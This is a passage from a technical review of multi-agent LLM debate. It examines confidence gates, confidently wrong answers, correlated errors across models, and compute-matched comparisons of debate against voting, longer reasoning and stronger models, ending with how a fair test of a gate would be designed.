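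Agreement among repeated samples was also a weak guide to correctness in Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course each drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so strong agreement hardly lowered the error rate. Skipping debate at 80% agreement or above would have left about 71% of the wrong answers without debate. When the smaller GPT-4.1-mini wrote out its reasoning, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Some GPQA questions may have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys, which would inflate these error rates.

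More recent models also give wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of about 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 were below 50. A provisional rescoring reclassified some of the answers first marked wrong, which lowered the 72% to about 50%.

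A model's forecast of whether it can solve a problem can be further off than its confidence in a finished answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and resolved 10.3% of them. Part of the gap comes from selection, since the model was more likely to choose problems it had overrated. The problems it resolved tended to have higher forecasts, so the forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking problems.

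Slightly changing the input may not expose a confident error either. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, found that overconfident errors were not clearly more sensitive to small perturbations than confident correct answers.

### Ranking six agents on the same problem

Jiang and colleagues tested confidence signals on harder questions before building SVR-MAD. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B or all running DeepSeek-V3.1, answered olympiad-level maths problems with short answers from IMO-AnswerBench. The researchers grouped the problems by how many agents were right before any debate. They then ranked the agents by minimum log-likelihood, perplexity or stated confidence, and checked whether the top agent was right.

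When at least four agents were right, the top agent was right 67% to 87% of the time, depending on the signal and model. When only one was right, it was the top agent 5% to 34% of the time. Jiang and colleagues read this drop as evidence that the signals become unreliable on hard problems.

Much of the drop would occur even if the agents were ranked at random, so the result is poor but seems less severe than the raw percentages suggest. Picking one of six agents at random succeeds 83% of the time if five are right, 67% if four are right, and 17% if only one is right. The signals were therefore not much better than chance on the easiest problems. On the hardest, the best signal beat chance and the worst did worse than chance.

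The test also differs from a gate in that it compares six answers to the same question, whereas a gate compares one agent's answers across many questions. Suppose all six minima lie between −0.1 and −0.3 on an easy problem and between −2.0 and −2.4 on a hard one. Even if the order within each problem were random, a gate with a threshold of −1 would correctly skip debate on the first problem and use it on the second. Conversely, a signal might rank the right agent first on every problem, but its overall level could vary so much between problems that no single threshold works.

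### Challenging the leading agent

SVR-MAD uses confidence only to decide which agent to test first. Its main signal is whether an agent keeps its answer after reading a different one.

1. All six agents answer, and each gets a starting score from a signal such as minimum log-likelihood.
2. The agent with the highest score becomes the leader. The system selects the highest-scoring agents that disagree with it, up to two for GPT-OSS and three for DeepSeek.
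3. The leader reads each challenger's answer in a separate exchange and either keeps or changes its own.
4. The system replaces the leader's score with its survival rate, (r − c)/D, where r is the number of times it kept its answer, c the number of times it changed it, and D the number of challenges.
5. If the leader has kept its answer every time, against at least two challengers for GPT-OSS or three for DeepSeek, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with whichever agent now has the highest score.

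A leader that keeps its answer through two challenges has a rate of (2 − 0)/2 = 1. A leader that keeps its answer once and changes it once has a rate of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Its rate can never return to 1, so the system can no longer accept it.

The budget is S(k + m) challenges, where S is the number per round, k is the number of different initial answers and m is the number of agents that gave the most common one. If three agents give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, then k and m are both 3, and GPT-OSS gets up to 12 challenges. When the budget runs out, each agent votes for the answer it gave most often after its challenges, with its initial answer breaking ties.

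Surviving a challenge is evidence of correctness only if right agents keep their answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose right agents keep their answers 80% of the time and wrong agents 40%. Each survival then doubles the odds that the agent is right. An agent that starts with a one-in-six chance of being right has odds of 1 to 5, and surviving two challenges raises those odds to 4 to 5, or a 44% chance. This assumes the challenges are independent, which is doubtful when the challengers are copies of one model.

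On problems that only one agent got right, the agent with the highest survival rate was right 47% to 49% of the time, 15 to 22 points better than the best confidence signal. On problems that two agents got right, it was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Survival is a much better signal on these problems, but it requires extra model calls that the other signals do not.

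The method depends on how readily agents change their answers when challenged. If they never do, the system accepts the answer of the agent with the highest initial confidence, and if they always do, it falls back on a vote. Both extremes are realistic. In the self-critique test by Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Llama changed every answer it had to question. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, observed the opposite in policy debates, where models arguing against identical copies raised their stated chance of winning from 64.1% to 75.2% over three rounds. Even when told that their chance was exactly 50%, models raised their estimate from 50.0% to 57.1%. Those models had to defend an assigned side, so they had less reason to yield than an agent looking for the right answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong agent can survive if the challenges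 are weak or the agent is overconfident.

### SVR-MAD against SID's early exit

The main experiment compared SVR-MAD with a version of SID's gate that skips debate when one agent's minimum log-likelihood is high enough. The second test set was a selection of non-maths multiple-choice questions from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a collection of expert-level academic questions.

| Model and test | Questions | SID skip rate | SID accuracy | SID tokens per question | SVR-MAD accuracy | SVR-MAD tokens per question |
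|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, IMO-AnswerBench | 297 | 60% | 38.7% | 85,500 | 42.8% | 82,100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 267 | 70% | 17.2% | 39,600 | 21.4% | 39,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, IMO-AnswerBench | 299 | 50% | 33.8% | 103,000 | 41.5% | 91,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, HLE | 276 | 60% | 14.1% | 33,700 | 16.7% | 30,300 |

SVR-MAD got between 7 and 23 more questions right and used slightly fewer tokens each time. The token counts are close because Jiang and colleagues started SID at a skip rate of 90% and lowered it in steps of ten points until SID either matched SVR-MAD's accuracy or used more tokens. The table therefore compares the systems at similar token counts, and SID might have been more accurate with more debates. They also left out SID's message compression, which they considered too computationally demanding for models of this size.

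SVR-MAD used 38% to 61% fewer tokens than the most accurate other debate system in each test, but its lead in accuracy was at most four questions, so its advantage over those systems is mainly in token use. In another test, with GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers kept the procedure but replaced the survival rate with confidence measured after each challenge. The best of these versions on each benchmark scored 3.4 points lower than SVR-MAD on IMO-AnswerBench (about ten questions) and 1.1 points lower on HLE (about three questions). This supports using the survival rate as the signal, at least on the maths problems.

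The results don't show how much accuracy SID lost by skipping questions the model was confidently wrong about, because the comparison has no version that debates every question among all six agents. SID's lower accuracy could also come from its debates. On the DeepSeek HLE questions, SID was no more accurate than a plain vote over the six initial answers, which used 9,800 tokens per question.

Jiang and colleagues also removed every question on which all six agents gave the same answer. This excluded many easy questions, where a gate could save the most by accepting one agent's answer without calling the other five. It also excluded every error that all six agents shared, which SVR-MAD could not have corrected because it needs a dissenting agent to issue a challenge. The experiment therefore covers confident errors only where at least one agent disagreed.

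### Whether other agents would make the same mistake

A defender of the gate can reply that if every copy of the model gives the same wrong answer, a debate among them will probably end with that answer, so skipping it saves computation without losing a correction.

The reply works best for the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Even for those errors, fifteen matching samples are compatible with up to about an 18% chance that the next sample will differ, so at least one of two more agents could give a different answer as much as a third of the time. The reply is weaker when the gate scores only the final answer after written reasoning. In the earlier gem example, such a gate would accept the wrong answer, even though a second copy would answer correctly 60% of the time.

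As described earlier, debate corrected some of Llama's unanimous wrong votes on MuSiQue, but HCP-MAD gained almost nothing by debating questions on which its two models already agreed.

A different model can help because it may answer correctly where the first is wrong. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen 2.5 14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. They also trained a detector on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B's internal states raised the detector's AUROC from 82.5% to 87.9%, while adding a small Qwen model's raised it only to 83.6%.

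Other measurements are less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

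The 60% and the 9.6% don't contradict each other. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the much larger Llama got right, and the answers were open-ended.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates a second model's accuracy from its independence. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

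p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering the second model's error rate to 10% reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate second model helps more than a less similar one.

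Their measurements with 15 open models support the same conclusion. They used linear classifiers to predict from each model's internal state whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Judging fixed claims is simpler than debating an answer, so these rates may not apply directly to debate.

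Some errors remain even with a very large group of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. No vote or router that picks one of the models' answers can exceed 94.8% accuracy on these 330 problems. A debate could in principle do better, because an agent might reach a new answer during the exchange.

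A majority vote can also reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding saw a similar pattern in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. Of the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same option on 10 (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance.

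The harm from skipping debate on a confident error therefore depends on which agents would have taken part. Debate among copies of the same model would correct few errors that all the copies repeat. A debate that included a more accurate model from another family could correct many more, even with the same gate, threshold and error rate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proposes starting debates with a more varied set of answers, but this doesn't help when the gate accepts the first answer, because no debate takes place.

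### When the same error rate does more damage

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in many uses some mistakes are worse than others. Kalai and colleagues propose test instructions that set a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. LASE's most confident answers, which were right 85.5% of the time, would average 0.855 − 0.145 × 9, or about −0.45 points. Without further evidence about which were right, saying "I don't know" would be better than accepting any of them.

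The penalty also strengthens the case for debate, but only where debate corrects more answers than it harms. In the better case of the earlier 1,000-question example, debating the skipped questions would gain 0.01 right answers per debate, below the 0.05 needed to justify one. With a 9-point penalty, turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 10 points, so the gain rises to 0.10 points per debate, above the same threshold. In the worse case, where harms outnumber corrections, the penalty makes debating even less attractive.

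Mistakes in opposite directions can also differ in how much harm they do. Yaldiz and colleagues describe an overconfident content filter that classifies harmful material as safe. In their moderation test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 88.8% accuracy after reinforcement learning with a calibration error of 10.7 points, which implies an average confidence above 99%. Few of its errors would fall below an ordinary threshold. If letting harmful material through is the worse mistake, a gate can require higher confidence for "safe" than for "unsafe", but this works only if scores near the top still separate right answers from wrong ones.

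A model can also be confidently wrong on questions that invite a particular mistake. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one Japanese sentence follows from another. Three models made 262, 96 and 214 errors with confidence above 0.95. More than 60% of these errors involved presupposition (information a sentence takes for granted) or pairs of sentences that look alike but where the second does not follow from the first. The models were usually less confident when they were wrong, but not on these items.

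A confidence threshold that works on an ordinary mix of questions can therefore fail on a batch made up largely of questions the model gets confidently wrong. A random audit of skipped questions would reveal the problem only if the sample included enough of these. Wording alone can also cause confident errors. Simhi and colleagues produced them by adding prefaces to questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly every time. With Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of high-probability errors under two different prefaces overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors, so some questions are prone to confident mistakes under more than one wording.

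## Voting, longer reasoning or a stronger model in place of debate

In the 1,000-question example, debating 300 questions takes 1,500 extra calls and gains 24 right answers. For each of those 300 questions, the same budget could cover five more samples and a vote, a much longer attempt by one agent, or one answer from a model that costs five times as much. A confidence gate works with any of these, because it only picks out the questions that need more work.

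Each option has its own chance r of correcting a wrong answer and its own chance d of changing a right answer to a wrong one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows that a round of debate raises accuracy only if the agents' starting accuracy is below r/(r + d). With the example's values of r = 0.25 and d of about 0.08, this break-even point is 76%. It would be 87% for a method with the same r and half the d, so a threshold tuned for debate can be wrong for voting.

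### Separating communication from sampling

In a debate, unlike with a single answer, agents read one another's work and there are more answers to choose from. PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) is a method for separating these two effects. Its clearest illustration uses results from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer averaged 67.0%, a vote over five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer, but about three points lower than a vote over the answers its own agents gave before debating.

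PACE records six resources for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. It then sorts comparisons by their baseline, which can be a single answer, a vote with no matched budget, a system matched on one resource, or a whole curve of accuracy against cost. If a baseline uses no more than the debate and does at least as well, that rules out a gain from communication at that budget. A claim that debate beats a baseline is fair only if the baseline uses at least as much as the debate.

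Matching the number of calls is usually too generous to debate, because second-round prompts are longer. For K agents and T rounds, with agents reading only the previous round's answers, the number of independent samples that uses the same number of tokens is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r now stands for the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With a 200-token question and a 300-token answer, r is 0.6, so a two-round debate among three agents should face a vote over about ten samples, not six.

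This matters for *Remember and Reweight* (2026), whose debate system adds a memory of past cases and weights agents by confidence. The system had higher average accuracy than a nine-sample vote on all three models tested. Both methods used nine calls, since the debate had three agents and three rounds, but by the formula an ordinary debate of that size uses about as many tokens as 16 samples of the same length. The vote's accuracy was also still rising as the number of samples increased from three to six to nine.

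Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied PACE to nine published studies. Across 474 comparisons with a vote or a budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate on average. A multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it lost its lead when the baseline was sampled repeatedly. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so the average does not describe the whole literature. It also covers many designs besides debate.

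A new experiment measured token use directly, running Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens per question. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so debate could still be modestly more accurate.

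The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which each agent read messages about a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones. It scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate. Voting on the first-round answers without debating would have used 78% fewer tokens and scored 0.8 points lower, well within the margin of error. Debate also led the agents to agree on wrong answers more often. They were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

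In a second task, five agents held different evidence, a setting where communication should help more. Each saw clues that pointed to the wrong candidate, plus a few of the clues that pointed to the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used about the same number of tokens. But the placebo debate scored 24.8%, random guessing would score 25%, and one agent with all the clues scored 92.5%. The agents failed to pool what they knew, so debate's lead over the vote is not a reason to use it.

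Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, explain why reading can hurt. If an agent has a fixed window of W tokens, a question of q tokens, a fixed overhead c and n − 1 messages of m tokens to read, the room left for reasoning is

W − q − c − (n − 1)m.

In a debate, messages from other agents take up context that an agent could use for reasoning. With a 2,000-token window, a 200-token question, 50 tokens of overhead and 300-token messages, an agent working alone has 1,750 tokens to reason with, compared with 1,150 in a group of three and 250 in a group of six. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, voting without communication matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of window and group size, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the window was large, so this objection to debate is strongest when messages are long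 and the window is small.

Choi and colleagues' theory of neutral exchange also favours voting, and Yoa and colleagues accept that voting is often better than a debate in which all agents play the same role. LASE did slightly better than a vote because its critics advised one leader.

### Equal thinking budgets for one agent and several

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which are those used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers.

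Their theoretical argument starts from the right answer Y, the full context C available to a single agent, and the messages M that agents write from that context. The data processing inequality says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Messages derived from the context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. It follows that the best possible predictor with access to C makes no more errors than the best possible predictor that sees only M, because it could always write the messages itself and apply the same rule to them.

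The argument assumes that the single agent can make full use of its context. A long multiplication problem contains all the information needed to compute the product, but a model can still get it wrong, and a second attempt can help without adding information. Debating agents also usually see the question as well as the messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result about shared evidence and points out that it doesn't show whether debate or voting is better when both use the same number of tokens, which has to be measured.

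The tests used four models and two question sets, FRAMES and the MuSiQue questions that need four facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set. In the "pick the best" system, several agents answer independently and a model chooses among their answers.

| Thinking-token limit | One agent | One agent, prompted to think longer | Pick the best | Debate |
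|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 33.7% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.6% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 39.7% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 41.1% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 500 tokens or more, one agent was slightly ahead on average. Raising a single agent's limit beyond 1,000 or 2,000 tokens barely improved its accuracy.

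The token limits were caps, and the systems used very different amounts. With Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue and a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent scored 27.1% using 1,462 tokens, while debate scored 24.4% using 4,465. This strengthens the result for the single agent, which scored higher with fewer tokens. At the 100-token limit, the difference in token use biases the comparison toward debate. Debate's large leads there were all with Gemini models, which can exceed the limit because it is only a guide. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an estimated 731 tokens of visible thinking in a debate and 177 alone.

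The main exception to this pattern is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. Debate beat the ordinary single agent at every token limit, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, and at 2,000 tokens it matched debate. Much of debate's advantage there seems to come from getting the model to think more.

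The study's debaters shared only their final answers, so critics had no reasoning to check, which may have made debate weaker than usual. The published confidence intervals also look too narrow, so small differences in the table mean little. For Qwen's single agent on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the interval is about one percentage point wide, but with 1,175 questions it should be about five.

Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when the single agent can't use its context well. They corrupted Qwen's reasoning text and compared the single agent with a pipeline of agents that work through steps in order. The pipeline overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the text or replaced it with random tokens, but not when they added irrelevant sentences. They did not test debate this way, so the result supports dividing up the work more than arguing about the answer.

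Longer reasoning can also mean revising an answer without outside input. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with agents that each corrected their own work in isolation, on a harder version of the GSM8K problems. Isolated correction did better with all three models. With Ministral, it succeeded where debate failed on 100 of the 300 problems (33.3%), while the reverse happened on 5.7%. On those 100 problems, the debating agents had usually found the right answer and then abandoned it. At least one agent had been right in the first round in 96% of them, and a majority had been right in 56%.

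### Paying for a stronger model

Tran and Kiela's figures also allow a rough comparison of debate with a stronger model. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents debating under the 10,000-token limit scored 35.4% and used 4,390 thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone under the 1,000-token limit, scored 41.3% and used 816. Counting only thinking tokens, Pro would be cheaper if its price per token were less than about 5.4 times Flash's. The comparison is imperfect because, according to the appendix, each model graded its own answers.

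In the argument study described earlier, Baba and Chudziak's stronger judge did nearly as well without a debate as their gated system.

A system can also combine the two. CascadeDebate places small group deliberations before escalation to a larger model or a human, so an uncertain question gets a cheap discussion first and moves up only if that fails to settle it. Suppose the deliberation costs D, the next stage costs L, and the deliberation settles a share s of the questions it receives. The average cost per uncertain question is D + (1 − s)L instead of L, which is a saving if

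s > D/L.

If a deliberation costs as much as five calls and the larger model costs as much as 20, the group has to settle more than a quarter of the questions to save money. If the next stage is a person whose time costs as much as 1,000 calls, the group breaks even by settling one question in 200.

The answers the group gives without passing the question on must also be right about as often as the larger model's or the person's would have been on the same questions. Agreement after discussion is a risky sign of accuracy, given how often the agents in the PACE experiment ended unanimous and wrong. A cascade that treated agreement as a reason to stop would never send those questions to the larger model or the person.

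### Conditional progressive pruning

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for debate. In its experiments, Grok 4.1 without reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral Small 3.2 debate for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, a small network selects which previous answers each agent will read. It makes these choices one at a time, each based on the answers already selected. Reinforcement learning rewards choices that turn a wrong answer right and penalises choices that do the opposite.

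The table gives accuracy, with cost in brackets as a percentage of the cost of a full debate. The researchers adjusted costs for the models' different prices. In the self-review row, one Grok agent reconsiders its own answer. The vote combines samples from all three models.

| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, one answer | 48.5% (11%) | 57.3% (14%) | 57.0% (12%) |
| Grok, self-review | 56.8% (28%) | 65.8% (33%) | 58.8% (33%) |
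| Vote | 64.0% (108%) | 62.7% (57%) | 66.2% (79%) |
| Full debate | 65.7% (100%) | 67.5% (100%) | 63.7% (100%) |
| Pruned debate | 68.2% (99%) | 68.7% (98%) | 66.3% (99%) |

Pruned debate had the highest accuracy on all three sets, and on MATH-Hard it beat a vote that cost slightly more. On GPQA the vote in the table cost much less, but a Grok-only vote cost 91% and still scored just 63.3%. On MMLU-Pro pruned debate led the vote by 0.17 points. The scores appear to be averages over six runs on 100 questions, so that lead would be one answer out of 600.

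The comparison with votes that used less of the budget may be fairer than it looks. For Mistral on GPQA, voting got the same score and used the same amount of the budget as a single Mistral answer. The reported scores are therefore probably the best each vote reached within the budget, and extra samples would not have helped.

Self-review is a stronger alternative to debate. On GPQA, it came within three points of pruned debate with a third of the compute. Ye and colleagues also gave single agents up to 60 chains of thought on MATH-Hard, and none scored above 51%. None of the three models was run as a reasoning model, so this result is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

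In the table, debate without pruning beat the vote by 4.8 points on GPQA and by 1.7 on MATH-Hard. Pruning raised the MATH-Hard lead to 4.2 points. In a rerun with Grok 4.3, pruning removed only about 2 of 18 possible links between answers, and accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 63.8% when a similar number were removed at random. When each round used a different model, pruning lowered accuracy on MATH-Hard from 69.5% to 67.2%. These results suggest that debate among different models can beat voting on some hard questions at similar cost, which fits the earlier evidence that copies of one model gain less from debating one another. That is a safer reading than the paper's claim that its result "ends the debate on whether MAD is valuable".

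### A fair test of the gate

None of these comparisons shows which method to use on the questions a gate selects. Debate might do worse than voting on a whole benchmark but better on the low-confidence questions, or the reverse. A fair test would compare voting, longer reasoning, a stronger model and debate on the same selected questions.

Each option should use the same number of measured tokens, including prompts, hidden reasoning and any calls the gate makes. Setting the same token cap for every option does not ensure this, as Tran and Kiela's token counts show. If the options use different models, they should also cost the same amount of money.

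The test also needs a gate that skips debate on randomly chosen questions at the same rate. Without one, a poor signal can look useful just because debate helps on average. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied whether claims are supported by evidence, and found that first-round confidence had an AUROC of only 0.535 for correctness. A gate built on that signal would be close to random selection.

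The published counts from two studies are enough to calculate the result of choosing questions for debate at random. Baba and Chudziak's gate gained a net 36 correct predictions from its 332 debates, while 332 random debates would gain about two, based on the average gain for all pairs. Hu and colleagues' gate achieved 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, while a random gate with the same debate rate would average 41.2% and 48.4%. Confidence or disagreement therefore helped select questions for debate in both studies.

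| Study | Same gate with several alternatives | Equal measured tokens | Random gate at the same skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No, only debate | No, a shared cap | Not run, but calculable |
| Baba and Chudziak | No, only debate | No | Not run, but calculable |
| Yoa and colleagues | No, the vote covers every question | No | No |
| Tran and Kiela | No gate | No, a shared cap | No gate |
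| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | No gate | Yes, against a curve of votes | No gate |
| Ye and colleagues | No gate | Similar cost in some comparisons | No gate |

No study in the table meets all three conditions. Hu and colleagues come closest because they tested a gate, a vote and a debate on the same questions, but the random router they published chose equally among three methods and was not matched to their gate. Their estimate of about 3.6 calls per question for the gated system is also too low. The gate requires three votes on every question, and a seven-call debate on a quarter of the questions brings the average to about 4.7.

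A proper test would need a large set of questions. If voting and debate differ in correctness on 20% of the selected questions, testing 300 selected questions gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for the difference in accuracy. Reducing this error to one point takes about 2,000 selected questions, or roughly 6,700 questions in total at the example's 70% skip rate.
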